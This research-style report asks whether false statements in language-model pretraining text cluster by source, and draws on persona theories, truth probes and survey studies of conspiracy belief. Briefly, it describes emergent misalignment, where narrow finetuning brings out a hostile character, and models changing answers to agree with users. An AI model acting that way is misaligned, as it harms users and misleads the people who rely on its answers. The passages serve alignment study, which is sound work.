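# Whether untruthfulness in training text forms one coherent cluster or many separate ones

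## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, an algorithm adjusts the model to predict each next word in an enormous quantity of writing, most of it from the internet. The writing includes the words of newspapers, health agencies, forum users, conspiracy sites and characters in novels. These sources differ widely in how often they are right, and almost none of the text is labeled true or false. A model can still learn something about reliability, because inferring who is writing helps it predict what comes next. What it learns should depend on how errors are distributed among the sources. If sources that are wrong about one subject tend to be wrong about others, a single internal variable for "untruthful source" would improve prediction across subjects. If errors have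 unrelated causes, a model should end up with several such variables, or with none.

Most people would guess that someone who claims on a web page that COVID-19 vaccines implant tracking microchips is also much more likely to be wrong about the Moon landings. Whether they are more likely to be wrong about tax law is less obvious. They are probably hardly any more likely to be wrong about long division, since whatever leads someone to believe in vaccine microchips need not affect their arithmetic. A model that had learned only one variable for untruthfulness would raise its estimate of error on all three subjects.

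Beliefs of this kind are common enough to show up in text on the internet. In a nationwide US survey, Lawrence Hamilton found that around 10 percent of respondents agreed with claims that the vaccines implant microchips, that NASA faked the Moon landings or that the Earth is flat. Those percentages don't show whether the same people agreed each time, or how much else they get wrong. In *Quasi-universal acceptance of basic science in the United States* (2025), researchers showed 782 participants the consensus answers to basic science questions and asked whether they accepted them. Participants who completely endorsed the flat-Earth theory rejected these answers more than twice as often as the average participant, but they still accepted 87.2% of them, compared with 95.1% for the whole sample.

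### The persona hypothesis

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses an imaginary encyclopedia to illustrate how a model might keep track of its sources. Some of its authors believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single, unnamed author. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but many of the articles do not, so a model that predicts them well has to infer from an article's opening lines which kind of author wrote it. Real text poses the same problem. After a sentence that treats rutabagas as sentient, a plausible continuation depends on what else someone with that belief is likely to believe.

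Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, turned this into a hypothesis about truth. They describe pretraining text as the product of two steps. A persona, which is a group of sources with shared features, generates individual sources; each source has its own beliefs and style, and generates statements. In their notation, a source's parameters θ come from a distribution that depends on the persona λ, and each statement x comes from a distribution that depends on θ. Their illustration puts the BBC and The New York Times in a truthful persona and InfoWars and Before It's News in an untruthful one. (Usage varies. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) a persona belongs to one speaker: it is whatever traits, values and style persist across that speaker's documents.)

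The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that a model infers from the context whether a truthful or an untruthful group of sources probably produced it, represents that group internally, and generates text to match. The second is that the model can do this only if the sources of truthful text share features. The second part matters more. No source is right about everything, so to have any general notion of truth, a model must connect, for example, a health agency that is right about vaccines with a tax authority that is right about deductions. If the two have nothing in common apart from being right, the model has no way to connect them. Joshi and colleagues tested the second part with artificial sources that write arithmetic equations.

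They take no position on what the shared features are, which might be formal prose or agreement on certain facts. They acknowledge that a "truthful persona" could therefore consist largely of good spelling and a sober tone.

Their definitions also limit what the hypothesis covers. Truthful text is text consistent with facts on which most experts in a domain agree. Untruthful text is "plausible but incorrect information that exists online and could mislead LLM users". They exclude blatant errors, as well as hallucinations (falsehoods that a model makes up without support in its training text). A botched long division on the microchip page would usually fall outside this definition. But part of the question here is whether unreliability extends to long division, so the term needs a slightly wider definition. In this report, untruthful text is any text that asserts what domain experts agree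 is false, whatever the writer's motive. A lie is untruthful text whose writer knows it is false.

### People, text and models

Three different claims are easy to confuse, though each can be true when the next is false. The first is that a person who holds one false belief is more likely than average to hold another. The second is that a false statement on a page makes further false statements on that page more likely. The third is that a model represents these patterns with a single variable.

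Correlated beliefs need not produce clustered text, because people do not write down everything they believe. Someone with mistaken views about vaccines, the Moon and income tax may post only about vaccines, or an editor may cut the rest. A few prolific writers can influence the text more than millions of survey respondents who never publish. Text can also cluster for reasons other than belief, as when a site's owner publishes whatever attracts clicks without believing any of it.

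Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, call the claim about text the Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. They present it as a simple way to quantify the persona idea. If a model represents a sentence about a Moon-landing hoax as false, it can give a higher probability to a continuation about a flat Earth.

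Even so, a model trained on text where falsehoods cluster may not learn a variable for untruthfulness. The clusters also have their own publishers' names, favourite topics and turns of phrase, and any of these may predict the next sentence just as well. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) documents this problem in software that detects fake news. In the widely used corpus it audits, a text's publisher and its truthfulness go together, so a classifier can sort true from false by recognising the publisher. Performance fell to near chance on LIAR, an outside collection of short claims, though some of that fall may come from the change from articles to single claims.

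A preference for true answers also does not show that a model has a variable for sources. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. When one consistent false rule produced the errors, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the size of the model, and Krestnikov attributes that shortfall to the length of the answers. The corpus had no reliable and unreliable authors to tell apart, so something else caused the modest preference for truth. The cause may be that random errors are hard to predict, but Krestnikov's attempts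 to confirm a mechanism of that sort failed.

### What one false claim reveals about its source

A small calculation shows what a model could gain if sources did fall into reliable and unreliable kinds. Suppose that half of all sources are unreliable and 80% of their claims are false, while the other half are reliable and 10% of theirs are false. Across all sources, the share of false claims is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

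Now a source of unknown kind makes a claim, and the claim is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the source is unreliable rises from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.8) / 0.45 = 0.889.

The probability that its next claim is false is then

0.889 × 0.8 + 0.111 × 0.1 = 0.722.

One false claim raised the forecast from 45% to 72%. A second would raise it to 79%, close to the 80% ceiling for a source known to be unreliable. If the first claim had been true, the forecast would have fallen to 23%. If errors were independent, the forecast would stay at 45% however many false claims came before.

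Philosophers have worked on more refined versions of this reasoning for decades. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2021), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare several Bayesian versions and find that subtle differences in assumptions lead to different behaviour. The version above makes two strong assumptions. The first is that a source's errors are independent once its kind is known, and the second is that the model can recognise the first claim as false. The second assumption is reasonable for the claim about vaccine microchips, since a great many other documents contradict it.

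The same result follows from a formula that does not mention kinds of source at all. For two yes-or-no claims with the same base rate of falsehood p and a correlation r between their being false,

P(second false | first false) = p + r(1 − p).

The forecast stays at p when r = 0 and rises to 1 when r = 1. In the example, 0.722 = 0.45 + r × 0.55, so r is about 0.49.

Ravfogel and colleagues also explain why training should push a model to use such a correlation. In their idealised setting, a document's answers are all correct with probability ρ and all random otherwise. If there are very many possible answers, a model that can distinguish the two kinds of document lowers its average prediction error on the second answer by the entropy of ρ, −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ). This reduction is one bit when half of the documents are correct, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Training therefore pushes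 the model less strongly to learn a variable for untruthfulness as falsehood becomes rare.

They also looked for the correlation in real text. In a corpus of 2,913 articles, 2.09% of the events that annotators had labelled with certainty were labelled "certain-false". The chance that two events from the same article both had this label was 0.09%, about double what independence would give. The formula then gives a conditional probability of about 4.3% and an r of about 0.02, which is a very weak link. A worse problem is that the label marks events that did not happen according to the text, whether or not the text is accurate. *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes the corpus, whose annotators judged each event from the text alone. If a report states that a driver braked but was unable to stop in time, "stop" gets the label, even though the report may be perfectly accurate.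 The figures therefore show that events which did not happen cluster in articles, but they are little evidence of whether false assertions do.

Survey results need similar care. The formula requires yes-or-no outcomes, but most published correlations between beliefs, such as belief in microchips and belief in a Moon-landing hoax, relate ratings on a scale of agreement, so they can't be used directly as r. If everyone in a survey rejects both claims, half of them strongly and half mildly, and the same people are strong both times, the ratings correlate perfectly although nobody believes either claim. Unequal base rates also limit the correlation. If half of the public believes one falsehood and a tenth believes another, the correlation between the two yes-or-no beliefs cannot exceed 0.33, even when everyone who believes the rarer claim also believes the more common one. Finally, each person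 counts once in a survey, whereas people count in a training corpus according to how much they write.

### One variable, several, or a general one with specific ones beneath it

The calculation treated all subjects alike, which in effect assumes a single variable. There are two main alternatives. A model might learn several unrelated variables, such as one for conspiracy writing and another for bad financial advice. Or it might learn a general variable with more specific ones beneath it, so that an error on one subject is some evidence of errors on all subjects, and stronger evidence of errors on related ones.

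The numbers above can be stretched to cover all three. Suppose that microchips and Moon landings belong to one family of subjects and tax law to another, and that in each family half of the sources are unreliable, with the same error rates as before. For the structure with a general variable, suppose also that a source's standing in one family matches its standing in the other three times out of four. After one false claim about microchips, the forecasts are these:

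| What the model has learned | Next claim false, on the Moon landings | Next claim false, on tax law |
|---|---|---|
| One variable for all subjects | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Separate, unrelated variables | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| A general variable with specific ones beneath it | 0.72 | 0.59 |

The column for the Moon landings is the same in every row, so an experiment that teaches a model one conspiracy theory and then tests it on another cannot distinguish the structures, however large the effect. The test needs a subject far from the one the model was trained on, and one on which sources sometimes err. Long division is a poor choice because hardly anyone publishes wrong answers to it, so even a doubled error rate would be close to zero.

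Joshi and colleagues found hints that the clusters may be narrow. They could predict whether a model would answer truthfully better on some topics than on others, with better results for economics than for stereotypes, and they suggest that there may be "much smaller clusters of truthful agents". In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose a mixed structure, in which a model's internal signals for truth range from fully general to specific to one domain, and the two kinds coexist.

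### Reading a model and changing it

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to compute the next word. Researchers can look for variables inside the model by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a property from these activations, such as whether a statement is true. If a probe for truth succeeds using only a weighted sum of the activations, its weights define a truth direction, which is a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate.

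Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of one class, such as the false statements, than to a randomly chosen member of the other. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes that Ying and colleagues trained on ordinary factual statements scored only about 0.55 on cases where a model had changed its answer to agree with a user. But a single probe that they trained on all their kinds of data together did well on every kind, so a general direction existed and the narrower training had failed to find it. The low score therefore doesn't prove that the two kinds of falsehood have nothing in common inside the model. These probes also detect whether a statement is true, which a model could represent without representing anything about who wrote it.

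Finetuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It allows a test by intervention, in which researchers train a model to give false answers on one subject and see whether its answers on other subjects change. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, predict such changes by asking what sort of character would give this answer to this prompt. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. Training on wrong medical answers is then evidence about that assistant's character, and several characters fit that evidence, including a malicious one and a sarcastic one. They use this to explain emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on a narrow dataset leads to harmful or hostile behaviour on unrelated questions.

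The character that finetuning brings out may well come from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in pretraining, and that a direction extracted from an early version of a model still steers the finished assistant. If so, the way errors cluster in the pretraining text could still matter after developers have trained the model to be helpful.

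## Surveys: do false beliefs go together in the same people?

Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied whether false beliefs go together in the same people, mostly by asking about conspiracy theories. Bruder, Haffke and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures*, ran a typical survey on an unusually large scale. They put 38 statements online in English, German and Turkish, and 7,673 volunteers rated how likely each was to be true, from 0 (certainly not) to 10 (certain). Thirty-three of the statements described specific theories, such as that Princess Diana's death was an assassination or that medical circles are hiding a cure for most cancers. The other five were general, such as the claim that secret organisations greatly influence political decisions. A person's answers to those five give a score for conspiracy mentality,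 a general tendency to believe in conspiracies.

Conspiracy mentality correlated with belief in each of the 33 theories. The correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.76 and averaged 0.58. Among 75 employees in Britain, most of them in insurance and finance, they ranged from 0.20 to 0.69 and averaged 0.50. These figures somewhat overstate how well belief in one theory predicts belief in another, because the conspiracy mentality score combines five answers and is therefore less noisy than a single answer.

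Dagnall, Drinkwater and colleagues (2015), in *Conspiracy theory and cognitive style*, compared responses to ten well-known conspiracy theories among 223 participants, who included students and staff of a Manchester university. All 45 correlations between the theories were positive, with an average of 0.40. They ranged from 0.23, for example between theories about John F. Kennedy and Elvis Presley, to 0.61, between theories about Princess Diana and Marilyn Monroe. Doubts about the Moon landings correlated at 0.51 with theories about the World Trade Center and at 0.38 with theories about climate change.

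This correlation between ratings can be roughly converted into one between yes-or-no beliefs by assuming that strength of belief in each theory follows a bell curve and that the top tenth of people on each curve count as believers. A correlation of 0.40 then means that about 27% of those who believe one theory also believe the other, compared with 10% of everyone, so most believers in one theory would still not believe the other. The corresponding yes-or-no correlation is only about 0.19.

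### What a general factor is

Factor analysis is a method for reducing a large table of correlations to a few unobserved dimensions that would produce roughly the same table. When one dimension accounts for much of the correlation among all the answers, psychologists call it a general factor. Its size depends on the average correlation in a simple way. If k statements all correlate with one another at r, the largest dimension accounts for

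(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the total variance in the answers. With ten statements and an r of 0.40, that is 46%. With ten unrelated statements it is 10%.

In *Measuring Belief in Conspiracy Theories*, Brotherton, French and Pickering (2013) found a general factor of about that size. They gave 489 people 75 statements about conspiracies in general and analysed 59 of the statements. The largest dimension accounted for 46.6% of the variance, and the next largest for 6.4%. By the formula, 46.6% among 59 statements corresponds to an average correlation of 0.46. The general factor is therefore mostly another way of describing the correlation between answers, and it doesn't explain why they correlate.

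Belief in conspiracy theories is also a matter of degree. When Brotherton and his co-authors gave a 15-statement version of the scale to 235 British students, the scores formed a rough bell curve centred a little below the midpoint, rather than separate groups of believers and sceptics. Granados Samayoa, Moore and colleagues point out in *A gateway conspiracy?* (2022) that most people believe at least one conspiracy theory but few believe the majority of them. A persona for conspiracy writing would therefore have no sharp boundary, and a model might do better by placing sources on a continuous scale than by sorting them into the two kinds in the simple Bayesian calculation.

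### The monological belief system

The best-known explanation for these correlations comes from a 1994 study by the sociologist Ted Goertzel. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Psychological Research on Conspiracy Beliefs* (Goreis and Voracek, 2019), Goertzel argued that conspiracy beliefs form a "monological belief system", in which each belief serves as evidence for the others. For example, someone who already thinks the government had Kennedy killed needs less persuading that it faked the Moon landings. People with such a system ignore new information that threatens it, or find a conspiracy that explains the information.

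Another explanation might be that the same people read the same websites. Swami and colleagues found a way to test this by making up conspiracy theories about the energy drink Red Bull, including one that the slogan about wings refers to laboratory rats that grew the beginnings of wings. When Brotherton and colleagues gave these theories to their students, belief in them correlated at 0.61 with scores on the general scale, compared with 0.75 for theories about the September 11 attacks. The students probably hadn't seen the Red Bull theories before, so shared reading can't explain most of the 0.61. Something about the person seems to influence whether they believe new claims.

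Beliefs in different conspiracy theories can go together without one being a reason for another. Sutton and Douglas, as reported by Dagnall and colleagues, argue that conspiracy theories do not necessarily support each other, that there is little direct evidence that they do, and that other explanations are more plausible. One such explanation is distrust. A person who thinks that authorities habitually lie will doubt the official accounts of both Kennedy's death and the Moon landings, without using either doubt as evidence for the other.

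Theories that contradict each other offer a way to tell these explanations apart, since one can hardly be evidence for the other. Wood, Douglas and Sutton found in 2012 that people who gave more credence to the story that Princess Diana faked her own death also gave more credence to the story that someone murdered her. Alsuhibani, Shevlin and colleagues (2022), in *Why conspiracy theorists are not always paranoid*, repeated the test with 1,519 UK adults and found a correlation of 0.39. Many psychologists describe results like these as belief in contradictory theories, but the correlation doesn't show that. Consider a survey with the following answers:

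| Share of respondents | Diana faked her death | Diana was murdered |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Definitely not true | Definitely not true |
| 40% | Not sure | Not sure |
| 5% | Definitely true | Definitely not true |
| 5% | Definitely not true | Definitely true |

Scored from 1 to 5, these answers correlate at 0.43, slightly more than in the real survey. Yet everyone in the table who believes one story firmly rejects the other, so nobody believes both. The correlation comes from the people who are unsure about both, which is a consistent position.

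*Contemporary trends in psychological research on conspiracy beliefs* (Pilch, Turska-Kawa and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey about the origins of COVID-19 that comes closer to showing real contradiction. A large majority of participants believed more than one theory, and beliefs in even contradictory theories were correlated. But this doesn't show that the same people believed both theories in a contradictory pair. The distinction matters for text because someone who is merely open to two stories is unlikely to write a page that asserts both. The evidence fits general distrust better than a system of mutually supporting beliefs, but it gives no reason to expect conspiracy writers to assert all the theories at once.

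### Where the cluster divides

Within the general factor in their survey, Brotherton and his co-authors found five groups of statements that went together especially closely, which they call facets: crimes by governments, cover-ups of contact with aliens, small groups that secretly run the world, threats to personal health and liberty, and the suppression of information. Averages for the facets correlated at between 0.49 (government crimes and aliens) and 0.84 (secret world government and threats to health). In the student sample, a model with five correlated factors fitted the answers better than a model with one. A general variable with more specific ones beneath it would produce this pattern.

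In a sample of about 120 British students, Bruder and colleagues compared conspiracy mentality with measures of paranoia, unusual personality traits and belief in the paranormal. Conspiracy mentality was the best predictor of belief in 30 of 33 conspiracy theories. Belief in psychic powers was a better predictor for the other three, which were two theories about aliens and the theory that the Apollo programme never landed on the Moon. The sample is too small to settle the exact order of the predictors, but the Moon landing theory, a standard example of a conspiracy theory, may belong partly with beliefs about ghosts and telepathy.

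Politics also divides the cluster. Uscinski, Enders and colleagues (2022), in *The psychological and political correlates of conspiracy theory beliefs*, asked 2,021 US adults about 39 theories and compared the answers with 15 psychological and political characteristics. Support ranged from 56% for the theory that more than one person was behind Kennedy's assassination to 5% for the theory that Osama bin Laden is still alive. A four-question measure of general conspiracy thinking correlated with belief in each of the 39 theories, at 0.44 on average.

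By contrast, party identity's correlation with belief in conspiracy theories averaged below 0.1, but it was positive for some theories and negative for others. Republicans and Democrats differed strongly on theories about Barack Obama's birth certificate, Hillary Clinton's dealings with Russia and Republicans stealing elections, but hardly at all on theories about the Moon landings, UFOs or mobile phones. On average, strong partisans of either party were no more inclined to believe conspiracy theories than weak partisans.

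Partisanship could roughly halve the correlation between beliefs in two conspiracy theories. If general conspiracy thinking were the only link between the theories, and each correlated with it at 0.44, they would correlate with each other at 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.19. If one also correlated with Republican identity at 0.3 and the other at −0.3, and party identity were independent of conspiracy thinking, that correlation would fall by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, to 0.10. Pilch and colleagues describe a similar effect in Venezuela, where belief in other conspiracy theories predicted belief in theories about COVID-19 only if both suited the same geopolitical sympathies. A false claim by a partisan source may therefore be good evidence of further errors in the party's favour but poor evidence of errors that help its opponents.

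Paranoia, the belief that others intend to harm oneself, is related to but distinct from conspiracy belief, the belief that powerful groups are deceiving the public. Alsuhibani and colleagues measured both in three UK samples, and in each one a model with two correlated factors fitted better than a model with one. The correlation between the factors was 0.42 in the first sample and 0.46 in the second, so people who believe in conspiracies are somewhat more likely to be paranoid, but many are not. Paranoia was also much more strongly associated with negative views of oneself than conspiracy belief was.

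The US survey also provides rare evidence about honesty, because it asked whether people share political information on social media "even though I believe it may be false". Agreement correlated with belief in conspiracy theories at 0.27 on average, and the correlation was statistically significant for 95% of the theories. Only general conspiracy thinking had a higher average correlation. The statement describes recklessness more than outright lying, and people may not answer it frankly. Still, the result suggests that honest error and carelessness about the truth go together to some extent in the same people. A dataset of their posts would then contain both, and a model could have trouble separating them.

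### Beyond conspiracy theories

Conspiracy beliefs cover a much narrower range than untruthful beliefs in general, so some studies have added other subjects, beginning with the paranormal. Grigoryev and Gallyamova (2023), in *Social Worldviews Predict the General Factor of Paranormal and Generic Conspiracist Beliefs*, surveyed 228 people and found that a bifactor model could describe their answers. In this model, each answer depends on both a general factor and a factor specific to its domain, either the paranormal or conspiracies. People who scored high on the general factor tended to see the world as dangerous but also as just. Conspiracy beliefs on their own were associated with seeing life as a competition in which one person's gain is another's loss, but paranormal beliefs were not.

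*The Generality of Belief in Unsubstantiated Claims* (Bensley, 2019) covered a wider range of beliefs. It gave 286 students in a US general psychology course six measures, which covered false conspiracy theories, conspiracy theories invented for the study, the paranormal, pseudoscientific fields such as astrology, poorly supported therapies, and popular misconceptions about psychology. All six correlated positively, some as weakly as 0.17, and they formed two factors. One contained the conspiracy theories and the other contained the science-related claims, and paranormal belief was closer to the second. The factors correlated at 0.61, which is high enough that they can equally well be described as a general factor with two specific factors beneath it, so this result agrees with the bifactor study.

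Bensley's students also rated ten conspiracies that really happened, such as CIA research in which US citizens received LSD without their consent. Belief in these true conspiracies correlated at 0.45 with belief in the false ones and at 0.51 with the general scale, and it loaded on the same factor. These beliefs apparently cluster because they all concern secret plotting by powerful people, whether or not the plot is real. A model that learned a variable for conspiracy-minded sources from such people should predict that they will make errors about aliens at Roswell but will be right more often than other people about the CIA's LSD experiments.

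Ordinary mistakes are a harder test of whether people have a general tendency to be wrong. Most of the misconceptions in Bensley's study are ordinary in this sense, involving no plot and no magic. Students saw 40 pairs of statements and chose the one in each pair that was more true. They picked the misconception 54.1% of the time, more often than the 50% expected from guessing. The number of misconceptions they picked had a correlation of only 0.25 with belief in conspiracies about science, and 0.19 with belief in conspiracies about governments and other powerful groups.

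The misconceptions hardly even clustered with each other. Bensley gives the reliability of the test, a measure of how consistently its questions rank people, as 0.50. For a test with k questions and reliability α, the average correlation between two questions is roughly

r = α / (k − (k − 1)α).

With 40 questions and a reliability of 0.50, the average correlation between answers to two questions, r, is about 0.02. These are yes-or-no outcomes, so the formula for forecasts applies directly. A wrong answer to one question raises the chance of a wrong answer to another from 54.1% to about 55.2%. The same students' answers to the 15 general conspiracy statements had a reliability of 0.90, which gives an average correlation of 0.38. Converting those ratings to yes-or-no answers would lower the correlation, but only to about 0.24 if half of the students agreed with each statement.

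Guessing probably explains part of the difference, since students who know nothing about a subject make unrelated errors. In an earlier study with more advanced students, the misconceptions test had a reliability of 0.74, which implies a higher average correlation of about 0.07. Bensley suggests that the two factors reflect different kinds of failure. Misconceptions may come mainly from a lack of knowledge, while conspiracy beliefs come from suspicious thinking that persists even in people who have the knowledge.

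Weak correlations between single errors can still add up. At a correlation of 0.02, seeing one false claim from a source is almost no help to a model in predicting whether another will be false. But a reliability of 0.50 means that a person's score on these 40 questions would correlate at about 0.50 with their score on another 40 of the same kind. A model that reads a long document, or learns to recognise a site from thousands of pages, could therefore detect a general lack of knowledge that it couldn't detect from a single paragraph.

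Alsuhibani and colleagues tested something close to arithmetic. They gave the 1,519 adults in their second sample seven short puzzles, with 30 seconds for each. In one, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Conspiracy belief correlated at −0.23 with the number of correct answers, so it accounts for about 5% of the variance. Education accounts for about the same share of the variance in conspiracy belief, according to research that Bale (2026) reviews in *Investigating the Stability of Conspiracy Mentality versus Specific Conspiracy Belief*. Unlike ordinary long division, these puzzles have an intuitive wrong answer. The correlation therefore suggests that people who believe conspiracy theories are modestly more likely to accept the first answer that feels right, but it gives little reason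 to expect them to have much trouble with arithmetic in general.

### Does one false belief lead to another?

If Goertzel was right that conspiracy beliefs support each other, people who adopt one should go on to adopt more. Testing this requires following the same people over time, but only 5.5% of the 417 studies that Pilch and colleagues reviewed did so.

In June 2020, Granados Samayoa and colleagues asked 501 US participants whether someone had deliberately released the COVID-19 virus and whether the authorities were exaggerating its danger. Six months later, 107 of them answered again. Those who had believed the COVID-19 theories were more likely to believe that there had been fraud in the 2020 presidential election, even after the researchers controlled for politics and earlier general conspiracy belief. Their general conspiracy belief had also risen relative to that of other participants.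 Each standard deviation of belief in the COVID-19 theories was associated with a later score 0.38 standard deviations higher than the earlier score would predict. In a British sample of 1,037 people, the figure was 0.16.

The British figure is the more trustworthy one because the sample is ten times as large, but it is weaker evidence of change than it looks. Belief in the COVID-19 theories correlated at 0.22 with conspiracy mentality at the start of the study, and conspiracy mentality at the start correlated at 0.60 with conspiracy mentality at the end. Suppose that nobody changed at all, and that the second figure is below 1 only because the questionnaire is noisy. Belief in the COVID-19 theories would then correlate at 0.22 with the final score as well, and the same analysis would give

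(0.22 − 0.22 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.22²) = 0.09.

More than half of the apparent effect could therefore arise without anyone changing. The actual correlation with the final score was 0.29, which leaves some room for a real effect. The study measured belief in the COVID-19 theories only once, so it also could not test the opposite direction, in which a general tendency leads people to believe new theories.

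Later evidence suggests that people's belief in conspiracy theories changes very little over time. For a master's thesis at Massey University, Bale analysed 25 monthly surveys of 986 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Lasting differences between people accounted for 91% of the variance in conspiracy mentality and 96% of the variance in belief in specific theories. Psychologists had argued that conspiracy mentality should be stable, like a personality trait, but that belief in specific theories should come and go with events. Some of the theories had few believers, which may make the answers look steadier than they would otherwise be. The results suggest that a steady slide from one theory to the next is uncommon, though they don't rule out that one belief led to another earlier in life, or that a pandemic can speed up the process. They also mean that a writer's views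 on these subjects are a good guide to the same writer's views a year or two later.

### Other ways to produce the same correlations

Careless answers can make unrelated beliefs appear to cluster, especially when the beliefs are rare. Suppose that 2% of a survey's respondents tick "yes" to everything to finish quickly, and that 5% of the rest believe each of two theories, with no correlation between the two beliefs. Across the whole sample, the correlation between the two answers would be 0.28, and someone who says yes to one theory would have a 33% chance of saying yes to the other, compared with 7% for the whole sample. If half of the rest believed each theory, the same careless group would produce a correlation of only 0.02. Uscinski and colleagues guarded against this by removing anyone who failed any of four attention checks or rushed through the survey. Open online surveys often have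 weaker checks, and correlations between their least popular theories deserve the most suspicion.

A habit of agreeing with statements is a milder version of the problem. Brotherton and colleagues originally included negatively worded statements, but these formed a separate factor based only on their wording. The researchers took this as a sign that people respond differently to such statements, and dropped them. All the remaining statements point the same way, so a person who tends to agree with anything gets a high score on every facet. The results from Dagnall and colleagues are somewhat reassuring. They also asked how truthful the official explanations were, and people with high scores on two conspiracy questionnaires rated them as less truthful, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.53. A habit of agreeing would have pushed these correlations upwards.

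The choice of participants and questions probably matters more. Brotherton and colleagues found their first participants through a psychology blog and a mailing list about the paranormal, and the link to Bruder and colleagues' survey spread through online forums. Such samples are likely to contain a larger share of firm believers and firm sceptics than the general public, which raises correlations. Nearly all the questions are about powerful people hiding things. A survey of beliefs about plots will find a factor for belief in plots, whether or not people's other errors are related. To find a general factor for untruthfulness, researchers would need to mix plots with common errors about tax, nutrition, history and the law. Bensley's study comes closest to this, and its cluster is the weakest.

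Finally, even a strong general factor doesn't require a general cause. Suppose distrust of authorities, reliance on intuition and ignorance of science vary independently among people. Suppose also that belief in vaccine microchips depends equally on distrust and intuition, belief in astrology on intuition and ignorance, and belief in a quack cure on ignorance and distrust. Each pair of beliefs shares one cause, so every correlation is 0.5. By the formula for the largest dimension, a general factor accounts for 67% of the variance, although none of the three causes affects all three beliefs.

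A model trained only to predict text might still benefit from learning that factor, because a false claim about astrology would make a false claim about a quack cure more likely, whatever the reason. But the model would make mistakes on a fourth subject, such as tax law, where errors had some other cause, and it could not learn this from the correlations among the first three beliefs.

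## Observed text: kinds of falsehood and the sources that write them

The text people publish does not always show what they believe. Miani, Hills and Bangerter (2021), in *LOCO*, point out that a sceptic may share a conspiracy page to criticise it, and a believer may keep quiet on a science forum for fear of ridicule.

Miani, Adornetti and colleagues (2026), in *Leave the world(view) behind, but keep the words*, tested whether belief in conspiracies shows up in writing. They measured how prone 385 participants were to such belief, showed them an apocalyptic thriller with an unresolved ending, and asked them to write an essay on what it meant. A language model then rated how conspiratorial each essay was. They predicted that believers would write more conspiratorial essays, but found no such association. Believers did use more words about deception and government, more sophisticated vocabulary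 and more complex sentences. An essay about a film is an unusual piece of writing, and people may save their theories for subjects they care about. Even so, survey correlations between beliefs may be a poor guide to which beliefs appear together in text.

### Nine kinds of falsehood

False sentences get into text for many reasons, and the reason affects what to expect next from the same source. The table gives one example for each of nine kinds of falsehood.

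| Kind and cause | Example | Cues in the text | The source's next claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate deceit: the writer gains if readers believe it | A shop advertises a tea that cures diabetes | Testimonials and urgency, or none if the liar is skilled | Likely to be false if that helps to sell tea, otherwise probably true |
| Conspiracy narrative: the writer distrusts authorities | Vaccines contain tracking microchips | Words about power, deception and harm | More likely than usual to allege another plot |
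| Partisan distortion: the writer is loyal to one side | A party blames its opponents for a rise in crime, when crime fell | Party slogans, one-sided choice of facts | More likely than usual to be false if that helps the party |
| Common misconception: the writer repeats what many people think | Humans use only 10% of their brains | Hardly any | About as reliable as an average writer's |
| Honest slip: the writer misread or mistyped something | The Battle of Hastings took place in 1606 | A conflict with the rest of the page | Almost certainly true |
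| Outdated fact: the world or the science changed later | A 1995 textbook lists Pluto as the ninth planet | An old date, old names and prices | True as of 1995 |
| Fiction: the writer is telling a story | Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street | Dialogue, chapters, a publisher's label | Invented if it concerns Holmes, often true if it concerns London |
| Satire: the writer is joking | The Moon has applied to join the European Union | Absurdity in the style of a news report | Probably another joke |
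| Quotation in order to refute: the writer is correcting an error | "Myth: 5G masts cause COVID-19" | Words such as "myth" and "debunked" | Probably true |

After a false sentence, the chance that the next claim is false may rise, fall or stay about the same. When it rises, it often rises only for certain subjects. A model that learned a single variable for "source of false sentences" would treat a health agency's list of myths much like a conspiracy site, and would predict both badly.

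Fiction, satire and quotation fall outside the definition of untruthful text, because their writers do not assert the false sentences as fact. But a model has to infer from cues whether a writer is asserting a sentence, and the cues overlap. In the LOCO corpus, which contains pages from conspiracy sites and mainstream sites, Miani and colleagues found that documents with more mentions of conspiracies also contained more words about crime (correlation 0.31), terrorism (0.33) and deception (0.21). When they removed the mainstream pages that mentioned conspiracies, the differences in vocabulary between the conspiracy and mainstream pages grew. People who write about conspiracy theories, including those who debunk them, apparently use some of the same vocabulary as conspiracy sites.

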